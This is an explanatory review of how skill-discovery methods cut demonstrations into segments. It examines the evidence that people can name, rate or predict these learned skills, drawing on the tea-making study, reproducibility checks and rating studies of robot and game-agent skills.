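# Human judgements of learned skills: naming, rating and predicting segments discovered from demonstrations

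## What learned skills are and what people are asked about them

Skill discovery is a branch of machine learning that cuts recordings of a task into pieces and looks for pieces that recur. The recordings may show a person in a kitchen, a surgeon controlling a robot or a program playing a video game. The recurring pieces are the skills, and they are mainly used to make new tasks easier to learn. A robot that can already go to an object and pick it up has less to learn in a new task than one that must work out every motor command from scratch.

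Such a method produces a set of numbered groups. Skill 7 has no name until someone looks at examples and decides that it is "picking up". Researchers often report that the skills make sense to people. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026), for instance, describes its skills as "semantically meaningful and strongly aligned with human intuition". Some researchers test this by asking volunteers. How useful the volunteers' answers are depends on what a skill is and on exactly what they were asked.

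### Demonstrations, segments, skills and options

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions taken in between. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, write it as (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T), where each s is a state and each a is an action. Some methods don't need the actions. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, use only images, which could make it possible to learn from ordinary unlabelled video. A segment is a continuous stretch of a demonstration between two cut points. A skill is a reusable piece of behaviour that an algorithm has found in several segments. The learned hierarchy is the algorithm's full description of the demonstrations in terms of skills and their order.

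The formal version of a skill is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

An agent may choose the option in any state in I. The policy then picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. β gives the probability that the option ends in that state. If it ends, the agent chooses again; otherwise, the policy picks another action. For example, an "open the door" option could have a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. The option would start only where there is a door and end once the door is open.

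This definition doesn't require an option to make sense to anybody. Sutton and colleagues count both a single muscle twitch and a journey to a distant city as options. They also allow options that time out after a fixed period, whether or not they have achieved anything, so a policy that waves an arm for three seconds and then stops is an option. The triple still helps in thinking about names, because a name can correctly describe what a skill does but be wrong about when it stops.

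### How a method finds skills

Most methods take roughly the same steps. They encode each moment or stretch of the recording as a list of numbers that summarises it, then group similar codes into skills, up to a maximum number set by the researcher. A penalty discourages solutions with too many pieces or too complex a set of skills. In the Minecraft experiments of Harvey and colleagues, for example, each video frame becomes 512 numbers and the algorithm matches each frame to a skill, with a penalty whenever neighbouring frames get different skills. A second algorithm then builds the hierarchy by finding pairs of skills that repeatedly occur next to each other and replacing each pair with a new, higher-level symbol. Fox and colleagues cut and group in a single step, by fitting a probability model whose hidden variables mark where one option ends and which comes next.

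The penalty matters more than it may seem to. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, point out that a model can reproduce its recordings perfectly with one skill for each whole recording, or with one skill for each single time step. Neither is any use. Their remedy is to charge for the length of the description, which they compute as

description length = n × H,

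where n is the average number of skills used per recording and H is the entropy of the skills, meaning the average number of bits it takes to say which skill comes next. If a recording has ten segments and the algorithm uses four skills equally often, each segment costs two bits and the recording costs twenty.

They tested this on 2,000 demonstrations in a small grid world where an agent fetches three objects in order, and compared the algorithm's cuts with the points where one fetch ends and the next begins. With the penalty, 90% of the cuts were in the right place, and they covered 94% of the true boundaries. A comparable model without the penalty covered 99% of the boundaries, but only because it cut after almost every action, and just 19% of its cuts were right. Both models could reconstruct the demonstrations. So different ways of cutting the demonstrations can fit them well, and where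 the cuts fall depends in good part on the penalty the researchers choose.

### A cup of tea, cut three ways

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) filmed three people as each made a cup of tea in a small university kitchen. A head-mounted camera tracked where they looked, and another camera filmed them from across the room. The task took about four minutes and involved 40 to 50 separate acts. One can describe it at several levels, since "make the tea" includes "put the kettle on", which includes "fill the kettle", which includes "lift the kettle" and "remove the lid".

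One such recording can be cut in three ways: (a) wherever the person moves on to a new subgoal, (b) wherever the speed of the hand changes sharply, and (c) every three seconds, regardless of where the person is in making the tea. The times below come from the session that Land and colleagues reported in full. They did not measure hand speed, so the piece in the hand-speed row is invented, as is the wording of all the names.

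| Rule for cutting | A piece it produces | A name that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Change of subgoal | From first sight of the kettle until it is on its base and switched on | "Putting the kettle on" |
| Change of hand speed | The free hand leaves the kettle and slows down at the tap | "Reaching for the tap" |
| Every three seconds | 0:12 to 0:15, the lid comes off on the way to the sink | "Taking the lid off" |
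| Every three seconds | 0:15 to 0:18, the hand is on the cold tap and then the water runs | "Filling the kettle" |
| Every three seconds | 1:18 to 1:21, the person looks out of the window while the tap runs warm | "Waiting for the water" |

Cutting demonstrations into three-second pieces works surprisingly well, partly because real acts in tea-making last about that long. Land and colleagues found an average of 3.3 seconds for acts that involved no waiting. A three-second piece will often contain most of one act, or the end of one and the start of the next, and a rater can name it from the object the person is holding.

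Cuts at changes of hand speed are better justified, since they fall near places where viewers feel that one thing has ended and another has begun. *Using movement and intentions to understand human activity* (2009) studied how viewers divide up films and found a strong link between changes in movement and the boundaries viewers marked, especially for small units. But in the simple animations of *Using movement and intentions to understand simple events* (2004), this link was stronger when a random process had generated the motion than when a person pursuing a goal had, so the link is not evidence of a purpose behind the movement.

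Researchers would most like to divide a recording where the subgoal changes, but these boundaries are the hardest to detect. Land and colleagues saw clear breaks between one object and the next, but found nothing in gaze or movement that distinguished the end of a subgoal from the end of any other act.

Viewers do have a sense of where goals change. Su and Swallow (2024), in *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception*, showed 135 students films of someone tidying an office and someone doing laundry. One group pressed a key whenever the action changed, about 18 times a minute, and another whenever the actor's goal changed, about 4 times a minute. In every condition, the presses clustered 1.4 to 2.9 times as much as randomly timed presses would, and neither visual change nor the moments when the actor touched or let go of things could explain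 the pattern. This is decent evidence that people pick up on more than motion. But the study measured agreement among viewers, who could agree on when a goal changed and still all be wrong about what the goal was.

There may also be no single correct way to divide an activity into segments. Sastre Gomez, Defina and colleagues (2025), in *Duration Is Not a Reliable Indicator for Anticipating Event Boundaries*, stress that the units depend partly on the observer as well as on the activity's physical structure. *Organisation of event files* notes that how finely someone divides "making tea" depends on what interests them at the time.

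### The three tasks

The simplest task is to name a skill. People watch several untitled clips that the algorithm has grouped into one skill, then write down a few words to name it. The researcher measures name agreement, the extent to which people working independently choose the same name. If six clips all show water running into a kettle, agreement should be high.

Rating a given name is less work. The person sees the clips with a post-hoc label, a name somebody chose after looking at the algorithm's output, and answers yes or no or gives a score. The result is an acceptance rate, the share of judgements in which raters find the label fair. Researchers can ask about a cut point in the same way. In a related format, people choose the better of two explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which describes a range of such tests, calls this one a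 "basic face-validity test made quantitative".

The remaining task, predicting or picking out, has two forms. In forward simulation, the person gets an explanation, such as a skill's name or a few examples of it, and a new starting situation, then says what the system will do. An answer is scored against what the system actually does, even if that is silly. In an intrusion test, the person sees a group of items, say four clips from one skill and one from another, and points to the odd one out. With five clips, a random guess is right one time in five. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* classes intrusion tests as a kind of forward simulation, because the person has to tell the model's real output from a corrupted version. Intrusion tests were first used on topic models, which sort words into themes, and *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations*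 (2019) applied them to recordings of many quantities changing over time.

Researchers can check whether a person has predicted a skill correctly or picked out the right intruder, but they usually can't check a name that a person offers or approves unless there is an independent record of what the clip shows.

### Four claims that the answers might support

When researchers report that people understood the skills, they could mean any of these:

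1. A segment can be named.
2. Different people name it alike.
3. The name helps people predict behaviour.
4. The segment matches a subgoal that the demonstrator had.

The list runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a surgeon's subgoal can be real and still mean nothing to a volunteer who has never held a needle driver.

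All the clock pieces in the table count as nameable. Viewers would probably all give the same name to some of them, such as the one where water goes into the kettle, but they would not all agree on others. For example, between 0:12 and 0:15 the lid comes off while the kettle is being carried to the sink, so one viewer may write "removing the lid" and another "carrying the kettle".

A prediction test is harder to pass by luck. Suppose an algorithm turned the piece from 0:15 to 0:18 into an option and a researcher called it "filling the kettle". Raters would accept the name, which describes the policy well enough. But the name gets the termination condition wrong. Anyone who used it to predict the option would expect a full kettle at the end, and this option stops after three seconds with the tap still running.

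The tea recording shows that a name can be useful without capturing the demonstrator's intention, meaning the subgoal pursued during the segment. (Su and Swallow call something close to this a goal, and keep "intention" for wider motives, such as drinking coffee to regain energy.) The tea-maker took the lid off the kettle on the way to the sink to fill it. About fifteen seconds later, as the tea-maker was putting the lid back on, someone remarked that the tea was for only one person, and the tea-maker took it off again, presumably to pour out some of the water. An algorithm that groups by motion would put both segments into one skill. "Removing the lid" is a fair name for that skill, most people would choose it, and it predicts the movement well, but the two segments served opposite purposes. Harvey and colleagues met the same difficulty in Minecraft, where walking towards wood looks exactly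 like walking towards stone from the player's viewpoint. Their algorithm can use the surrounding frames to tell the two apart, but a rater who sees only the clip cannot.

Comparing an algorithm's cuts with expert annotation gets a little closer. Fox and colleagues ran their method on recordings of surgeons practising with a robot, and 72% of its boundaries had exactly one expert mark in a 300-millisecond window around them, compared with 14% for random guessing. This large difference suggests that the method found real structure. However, the experts were labelling the activity they saw in each frame, so their labels still describe it from outside.

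The three tasks therefore give direct evidence on whether people can name a segment, whether they name it alike and whether the name helps them predict. Unless the demonstrator's plan is already recorded, researchers have to infer whether the segment matches one of the demonstrator's subgoals, because the people answering see only clips and labels. In the grid world of Jiang and colleagues, the demonstrator was a search program with a list of objects to fetch, so the researchers could check the segment boundaries against the fetches without raters.

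## Names that researchers give to the skills they discover

Researchers have usually named the skills they discover before any volunteer sees them. They train a model, decide how many skills it may use, watch some examples, and print a few clips or a plot with names beside them. This is legitimate, and readers learn more from the names than they would from labels like "skill 7". But the researchers can choose freely at almost every step, and readers mostly see only what the researchers chose.

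### From a trained model to a name

The choice of recordings affects which subtasks researchers call reusable skills. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* uses 71 successful demonstrations of three tasks, each with four subtasks, from a public set recorded in a simulated kitchen. The set has seven subtasks, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. The paper calls a subtask a reusable skill if more than one of the three tasks includes it. Opening the microwave meets this definition, but moving the kettle doesn't, because only one of the chosen tasks includes it.

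Researchers also control the number of skills, or their length, which has much the same effect. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, set a maximum number before training and afterwards keep only the skills that occur often enough. Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Action Model*, leave the number open, but one term in their training objective controls the average length of a segment. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, use a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups, but they had to choose the length of the pieces to be clustered, and they did so partly by the "quality of clustering". Tidy groups are unsurprising if a researcher tries several lengths and keeps the one that gives the tidiest groups.

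A researcher then watches examples of the skill, which may have hundreds of segments. The researcher can draw some at random, take those closest to the middle of the group, or stop at the first few that look alike. Random draws give the most representative sample, while segments from the middle make the skill look more uniform than it is. The researcher also has to decide whether to watch each segment alone or the whole recording around it. Researchers who already know what the recordings show, such as pouring and stacking, have likely names in mind before they watch a clip.

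Many papers print a plot of the segments' codes as well as clips, or instead of them. Each code may be 64 numbers long, so a technique called t-SNE places the codes on a two-dimensional plot while trying to keep close neighbours together. The researcher then names regions of the plot, deciding by eye where one ends and the next begins. The distances between far-apart groups mean little.

Researchers choose how to word a skill's name. "Moving the arm forward", "reaching" and "going for the cup" could all fit the same clip, though they attribute very different amounts of purpose to it. Researchers also decide which skills to name. Deshmukh and colleagues found 28 clusters in their three main environments and illustrated nine of them with names. They present the nine as examples, which is fair, but readers can't tell whether the other 19 would have been as easy to name.

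### Names by resemblance

In *Discovering Motor Programs by Recomposing Demonstrations*, Shankar, Tulsiani and colleagues (2020) looked for skills in recordings of a two-armed Baxter robot whose arms people had guided by hand through 20 tasks, including pouring, stacking and opening bottles. One neural network turns a recording into a sequence of codes, and another turns each code into a short movement. The two networks learn together to reproduce the recording by joining the movements end to end, and training adds a small penalty for each extra movement.

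To see what the model had learned, the researchers ran 500 randomly chosen new recordings through it and plotted the resulting codes with t-SNE. Similar movements appeared close together, with reaching in one part of the plot, returning in another, and movements with both arms in a couple of others. Beside the plot, the researchers printed a few sample movements, each labelled with what it "resembles".

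Resemblance is a modest claim, because it means that a segment can be named, at least by the people who built the model. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, the skills are described as "semantically meaningful", which suggests more than that.

Two of the same researchers, Shankar and Gupta (2020), soon applied a different model to the Baxter recordings in *Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference*. They again found groups of reaching, returning and pushing movements, which they said "correspond directly to traditional notions of skills". The earlier model had grouped left-arm and right-arm reaching together, and the researchers noted with interest that it picked up on "the trend of the motion". The later model separated the two arms, which Shankar and Gupta called "expected in a bimanual robot". Each comment is sensible, but together they show how easily researchers can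 judge a grouping to match human notions of a skill, since they accepted both combining the arms and separating them.

Shankar and Gupta also tried recordings of people wearing motion-capture markers. They admit that the resulting plot is "not as clearly structured" as the ones for robots, and attribute this to the much wider range of movements. They still name running, walking, jumping, fencing and boxing skills. Several of these are activities that the people were recorded doing. Any part of a running recording looks like running, so a model could place its cuts badly and still produce a skill that fits the name.

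### What 58% measured

Shankar and colleagues did not stop at a plot. They also tested whether human labels could be carried over from one recording to another, which went as follows:

1. They annotated 60 test recordings, three from each task, marking where each of ten kinds of movement, such as reaching, twisting and pushing, began and ended.
2. They ran annotated recordings through the model and copied the labels onto the model's own pieces. This gave them a small library of labelled pieces.
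3. For a new recording, they took each piece that the model produced, found the library piece with the most similar code and copied its label.

On 30 held-out recordings, the copied labels were right 58% of the time. An ordinary supervised network trained on 30 annotated recordings to predict the labels directly was right 54% of the time.

The model could have failed this test, since copying labels between similar codes would have worked badly if those codes had represented unrelated movements. So the codes do carry information about the kinds of movement that the researchers had in mind. The comparison with the supervised network is weaker evidence, because the skill model had first learned from about 5,900 unlabelled recordings, while the supervised network had only its 30. One would expect the extra data to help, and four percentage points on 30 recordings is a small lead.

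Neither figure shows whether the model's cuts are any good. Testing that would require a baseline that cuts the same recordings at fixed intervals, gives each piece a code and copies the labels in the same way. Such pieces might do quite well, because handling an object tends to start with a reach and end with a return, so a piece's place in the recording helps predict its label. The closer the fixed pieces came to scoring 57%, the less the model's choice of where to cut would have added. Shankar and colleagues did not run this baseline or the simplest one, which is to give every moment the most common label.

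The labels were also the researchers' own, so the test measured how well the codes fit one team's ten-word vocabulary. Another team might have divided the movements differently.

### Skills in 2024 and 2026

Newer models can learn from video alone, but the naming has changed less than the models. Kim and colleagues start with a code for the motion between two nearby frames. Their model then compares learned summaries of successive codes and computes

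p = ½ (1 − s),

where s is the similarity of the two summaries, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. A new segment starts whenever p reaches 0.5, which means whenever the similarity falls to zero or below. The method thus looks for places where the motion changes, and its cuts have more in common with the changes of hand speed in the tea recording than with the changes of subgoal.

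Kim and colleagues say that the resulting segments are "semantically meaningful". As evidence, they show a robot recording with its segments in different colours and describe each one. The gripper moves over to a bowl in segment 2, picks it up in segment 3, and carries it to its destination and puts it down in segment 4. These descriptions are accurate, but nobody outside the team judged them. Describing segments this way can also fit almost any stretch of video, because several actions can be joined with "and". Here, approaching the bowl and picking it up count as two skills, while carrying it and putting it down count as one.

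The paper's numbers measure only how often a robot succeeds at simulated tasks. On a set of long tasks, with a tenth of the usual demonstrations, the method succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 23% for a strong existing method. The model produces segments at two levels, one shorter and one longer, and the researchers tested both as skills. After training on robot videos, both levels gave 90% success. After training on human videos, the longer segments gave 94% and the shorter ones 89%. Success rates therefore do not single out one way of segmenting, and a viewer would have given the segments at the two levels different names.

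*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* uses stronger wording in a section headed "Skill Human Knowledge Alignment", but no people took part in the evaluation. The evidence is a plot in which each dot is a segment, coloured by the subtask recorded for it in the dataset, and a star marks the centre of each cluster. In one respect this is better than naming by resemblance, because the colours come from an existing record instead of the researchers' impressions. The dots of each colour are spread out, but the stars are clearly separate, so the method has picked up real differences between the subtasks.

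The word "human" is questionable. The paper points out that the microwave and the hinged cabinet are next to each other in the plot, and explains that opening either involves a rotating movement of the arm. That explanation may be right, but the plot uses principal component analysis, which keeps only the two directions in which the codes vary most, so two clusters that touch in the plot may be far apart in the full set of dimensions. Seven subtasks also make 21 pairs, some of which have to be neighbours, and a shared feature would be easy to find for most pairs.

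When ten demonstrations of a task all show the same neat sequence of skills, the neatness also comes partly from the method. The method receives a label saying which of the three tasks each demonstration shows. It then works out the most typical order of skills for that task and makes every demonstration of the task follow it, and it may add a cut that one demonstration lacks and the others have. This is a reasonable way to prepare data for training a robot.

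Fu and colleagues are more careful to say that the names are their own. They used a simulated household in which an agent does chores such as putting a microwaved potato in the sink. They trained their model three times from different random starting points and found five skills that appeared every time. They looked at the segments for each of these skills, worked out what it seemed to be, and captioned the result as "our interpretation". They conclude that people could interpret the skills "to some extent".

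They also give readers a way to check the names. For each of the five skills, a chart shows what share of its actions were turning, picking up, moving ahead and so on. In the skill called "navigate in kitchen / bedroom", more than 70% of the actions were moving ahead. This is good evidence for "navigate" but no evidence for "in kitchen / bedroom", because moving ahead is the same action in every room.

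Training three times is a useful precaution, since a skill that appears in only one run may be an accident of the starting point. But a person still has to judge which skills are the same across runs, because skill 3 in one run may be skill 8 in the next. The researchers presumably matched them by eye.

These skills should also be easy to name because they were built from pieces that already had descriptions. Before any skill discovery, the language model GPT-4 used the goal and the list of actions to cut each recording into pieces of up to five actions and write a short description of each, such as "Navigate to kitchen step 1". The main algorithm could merge those pieces but never split them, and it had access to the descriptions during training. Fu and colleagues credit this design with making the skills interpretable. A fitting name is therefore weaker evidence that the method found structure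 that was there without the descriptions.

### The submarine, the cheetah and the lava

Other researchers seldom check published skill names, but two teams tried to reproduce the work of Deshmukh and colleagues.

The original aim was to explain an agent's decisions by pointing to the recordings it had learned from. The method turns each recording, or piece of one, into a code and groups the codes into clusters. It then trains a new agent for each cluster, using all the data except that cluster. If the new agent acts very differently from the original in some situation, the missing cluster helps explain what the original did there. When several clusters make an equally large difference, the method picks the one whose removal changes the data as a whole the least.

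The explanation is easier to follow if the clusters have names. Deshmukh and colleagues gave three example names for each of their main environments. One environment is a grid world with walls, goals and lava. Another is Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine that shoots at enemies and has to refill its oxygen. HalfCheetah is a simulated running body that an agent moves by applying forces at the joints. The last column of the table shows the results of the first attempt to find the same behaviours again.

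| Environment | What went into the clusters | Clusters | Named examples | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 60 whole recordings | 10 | Achieving the goal in the top right corner; mid-grid journey to the goal; falling into lava | 3 of 3 |
| Seaquest | 30-step pieces of 717 recordings | 8 | Fighting with head out; submarine bursts; filling oxygen | 1 of 3 |
| HalfCheetah | 25-step pieces of 1,000 recordings | 10 | Forward stride; jumping on hind leg; running with head down | 0 of 3 |

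In Seaquest and HalfCheetah the pieces all have the same length, so the algorithm did not choose where they began and ended. The name "filling oxygen" may describe what the pieces have in common, but not where the filling starts or stops, as with the three-second "filling the kettle" in the tea recording.

In the grid world, the method traced half of the agent's decisions to cluster 6, which has no published name. It traced another three-eighths to "Mid-grid journey to the goal" and none to the other two named clusters. In Seaquest, the three named clusters together explained a larger share, about two-thirds of the decisions.

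Deshmukh and colleagues described their clusters as "semantically meaningful" but left a closer analysis of the behaviours to future work. Their study with ten volunteers used only the grid world and asked which recordings best explained a decision, not whether the names fitted. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) carried out the closer analysis in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study. Most usefully, they replaced impressions with measurements. For instance, falling into lava brings a reward of −1 in the grid world, so one can count the recordings in a cluster that contain this reward and look for a cluster where they make up over 90%.

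By such tests, they recovered all three named behaviours in the grid world, one of three in Seaquest and none in HalfCheetah. They also found none in two more Atari games, Breakout and Q*bert. The Seaquest count is slightly uncertain, because their appendix also links two clusters to the submarine bursting, which seems inconsistent with a score of one in three. Still, the number recovered clearly falls from the simplest environment to the most complex.

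The missing behaviours may have been there originally, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues list several other possible reasons for not finding them. The original code was not available for every environment, so they had to rebuild parts of the method, and the original description left some settings unclear. They used a newer version of Seaquest, and the difficulty mode may have differed. They also had less computing time for training. Any of these differences could shift the codes and so place them in different clusters.

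Two explanations therefore remain. Either the original clusters were as described and the rebuilt method produced different ones, or the original names came from a few striking clips that did not represent their clusters well. Running the measurements on the original clusters would settle the matter, but nobody else can regenerate them without the code.

The first explanation is more charitable, but if a different game version or a few unclear settings can make "filling oxygen" disappear, the name describes the result of one particular run. It would be wrong to present it as a skill that the recordings contain and that any competent method would find.

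The success in the grid world is also fairly easy to explain. The codes there summarise the states, actions and rewards of a recording, and only lava gives a reward of −1, so a clustering algorithm can readily group the lava recordings. "Running with head down" has no such marker. Two careful people could set different limits for how low the head must be and for how long, and so disagree about whether the cluster exists. Some of the failures in HalfCheetah may be due to names that were too vague to test.

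A second team, Aaldering, Feng and colleagues, judged the method more favourably in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (2024). They had the original code for the grid world and wrote their own for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. They also tried other ways of clustering and ranked the recordings within each cluster. Their results "affirm the effectiveness of the method", but this doesn't settle whether the names were right, because the method can trace decisions to clusters whatever the clusters are called. They also ran a larger study with volunteers, who found the explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had been unable to find the named behaviours in those environments, although the two teams were measuring different things.

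### In defence of the names

Most of these researchers wanted skills that make new tasks easier to learn, and they tested that properly, but they weren't trying to prove anything about names. With the skills of Shankar and colleagues, a simulated robot learned a reaching task about a hundred times faster than without them. On short household subtasks, the agent of Fu and colleagues succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 47% for the compression method of Jiang and colleagues. Neither experiment used the names, so the results don't show whether they were well chosen.

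Names also help readers find their way around a plot. Hundreds of unlabelled dots are close to useless to a reader, but a label such as "reaching, top left" at least shows them where to look. A name can also make a paper easier to refute. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could test "falling into lava" because Deshmukh and colleagues had published that name. If the original paper had said only that cluster 9 was coherent, there would have been much less to check.

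Researchers often make modest claims where they name the skills. They use phrases such as "resembles", "our interpretation" and "to some extent", which fairly describe what a researcher learns from watching clips. Abstracts tend to omit these hedges. In their abstract, Shankar and colleagues write that they demonstrate, "both qualitatively and quantitatively", that their skills capture semantically meaningful aspects of a demonstration. The qualitative evidence is the labelled plot, and the quantitative evidence includes the 58% figure.

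Sometimes the wording also implies a purpose. In one HalfCheetah example, Deshmukh and colleagues trace a set of six joint forces to recordings in which the body rises from the ground. They say this explains the forces through the "simple semantic intent of getting up from the floor". "Getting up" describes the visible movement well, but the agent had learned to choose forces that bring reward. A viewer can't tell from the clips whether getting up was a separate subgoal or just what happens when a fallen body starts to run again.

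## Asking independent people to name skills or to rate given names

Independent people have less reason than a model's builders to see the skills the builders hoped to find, so their names and ratings can be stronger evidence. Ratings are easier to quantify than freely chosen names, but they are a weaker test.

### Free naming

After people name the unlabelled clips, someone merges names that mean the same thing, and the researcher scores how well the names agree.

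One possible score is the entropy of the names,

H = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where p is the share of people who gave a particular name and the sum runs over all the names. If everyone writes the same name, H is zero. If ten people write ten different names, it is about 3.3 bits.

Suppose ten people watch clips of a robot arm moving towards a cup. Six write "reach", two write "move arm" and two write "approach cup". Then

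H = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.37 bits.

"Reach" and "approach cup" seem to mean the same thing here. Merging them splits the people eight to two, and H falls to 0.72 bits. A more lenient researcher could argue that reaching is a way of moving the arm, merge all three names and report perfect agreement from the same answers. The measured agreement therefore depends on the merging rule. Ideally the researcher would choose the rule before collecting any names, or have the names merged by someone who doesn't know which clips they came from.

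The choice of names to merge also affects what people agree on. Merging "reach" with "move arm" also gives 0.72 bits, but the eight people then agree only that an arm moved. If "reach" is merged with "approach cup" instead, they agree that the arm was moving toward something.

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, collected descriptions of a few thousand robot recordings from crowd workers. They point out that "pick up the blue marker" and "grasp and lift the blue marker" describe the same task, while "pick up the marker" could refer to a blue marker or a green one. Their training procedure still treats differently worded descriptions as different tasks, which they accept is sometimes wrong. A robot can learn despite such errors, but in a naming test, counting synonyms as different names would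 make people seem to disagree far more than they do.

Low entropy for each skill also doesn't show that the names distinguish the skills. If ten people call every skill "moving the arm", H is zero for each skill. To detect this, a researcher can pool the names from all the skills and compute H again. With four skills, the pooled H is 2 bits if each skill has its own unanimous name, and zero if all four are called "moving the arm". The pooled H minus the average H within a skill measures how much information a name gives about which skill the person was watching.

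When two people choose names from a fixed list, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of clips on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used every name just as often but assigned the names to clips at random. Suppose two people label 20 clips as "reach" or "return" and agree on 16, so pₒ is 0.80. If both use each name half the time, pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. If they still agree on 16 clips but both say "reach" for 18 of the 20, pₑ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

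Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. As *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation* (2026) explains, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. The same paper gives a good reason not to rely on the scale alone. One of its language-annotation categories reached a kappa of 0.652, but the researchers still classed it as too loosely specified. The figure reflected only the items on which two annotators happened to choose the same label in the first round.

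### A shortage of naming studies

Very few studies seem to have asked lay people to freely name learned skills and then measured how much they agreed. Nair and colleagues did ask workers to write descriptions in their own words, but of whole recordings, and they used the descriptions to train a robot.

Woods and Seifi (2026), in *SkillComposer*, came close to asking lay people about learned skills. Their system finds sequences of commands that recur in robot programs and turns each into a new command, which a language model names, for example "hand_object_to_user". Woods and Seifi interviewed 12 people with little or no experience of robotics or programming, and one topic was how meaningful the learned skills were. They report that 11 of the 12 preferred the system to a simpler one, but they give no results about the names. The language model also had an advantage in choosing names, because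 it could see the requests that users had typed.

Other researchers replace people with a program. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, argue that people readily sort behaviour into everyday categories such as running or kicking a ball, and they use these labels to guide an agent as it learns skills. But a program supplied the labels in nearly all their experiments. In the one trial with people, the authors themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, using still pictures of paths across a circular room. They disagreed with the program 30% of the time. When paths stopped just outside a target region, the program rejected them but the people often accepted them.

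A year earlier, the same team had taken a similar approach in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025), which simulated people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Again, the only real answers came from the authors. Simulated answers can test whether an algorithm can learn from feedback, but they can't show whether people would give a skill the same name. A 30% mismatch in such a simple task suggests that they are a poor substitute for real answers.

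### Rating the skills of game-playing agents

Ratings of learned skills are easier to find. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, trained agents to play simple video games and added a module that sorts each moment of play into one of eight clusters. They cut recordings wherever the cluster changed and grouped the clips by cluster. Then they paid 15 people $15 each to watch the clips and rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person covered two of the three games, so each game received ten sets of ratings.

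Average scores were high in every game, ranging from 4.10 to 4.30 for the statement that a cluster's clips consistently show the same skill and from 4.16 to 4.36 for the statement that they match the given description. The raters also agreed that the skills helped them understand the game and the agent's decisions, with averages between 4.10 and 4.50.

Some of the published descriptions, however, are easy to match because they offer alternatives, which lets them fit more clips. In the game Ninja, the description of one cluster begins "Two interpretations are present" and then gives both. In Jumper, where the agent searches a cave for carrots, one cluster shows it approaching a carrot "above or left". Zhang and colleagues say they chose eight clusters mainly because, with that number, most clusters had a single interpretation.

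Zhang and colleagues also tested another Jumper cluster, whose published description is "The agent is touching the carrot below." They noticed that some frames in the cluster had no carrot, so they erased the carrot from a frame that had one. The model still put the frame in the same cluster. It was apparently responding to a radar display in the corner of the screen, which shows the direction and distance of the carrot. Raters could not have seen this from the clips. Someone who watches them sees the agent touching carrots and can reasonably accept the description, even though it is misleading about why a frame belongs to the cluster.

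It is also hard to tell how good a score of 4.2 is, because Zhang and colleagues did not show the raters clips from an untrained version of their model. They had such a version, which also sorted play into clusters, but they compared it with the trained version only on other measures.

### Two-armed robots and nine reviewers

Lu and Pan (2026), in *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, asked people to judge cuts as well as labels. They used 87 recordings of a real robot with two arms on a moving base, three recordings for each of 29 tasks such as folding clothes and boiling water. Their method works as follows:

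1. It cuts a recording where the movement of the arms, base or torso starts, stops or changes direction, and absorbs pieces that are too short.
2. The vision-language model GPT-5.5, which takes images as well as text, describes what each arm and the base are doing in each piece.
3. A set of rules merges neighbouring pieces whose descriptions belong to one continuing action.

The method doesn't group segments from different recordings into reusable skills, so the study tests segments and labels, not a learned hierarchy. The study is still unusually informative because Lu and Pan publish the raw counts.

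Nine reviewers took part, three for each set of 29 recordings. Seven of them worked regularly with robots. For each short clip, they saw the video beside timelines showing the cuts and descriptions. They then judged whether the cuts divided the motion fairly and whether the labels for the left arm, the right arm and the robot's body were correct, answering "Fair", "Not fair" or "Cannot judge". Lu and Pan left out questions about an arm or body that did nothing in the clip.

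| What reviewers judged | Fair | Not fair | Cannot judge | Acceptance rate | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time divisions | 903 | 95 | 10 | 90.5% | 73.5% |
| Body labels | 264 | 27 | 0 | 90.7% | 77.3% |
| Arm labels | 1,074 | 291 | 6 | 78.7% | 56.7% |

The 90.5% acceptance rate is the share of judgements, excluding "Cannot judge" answers, in which a reviewer found a clip's divisions fair overall. Each answer covers a whole clip, so the rate doesn't measure how many individual cuts were right.

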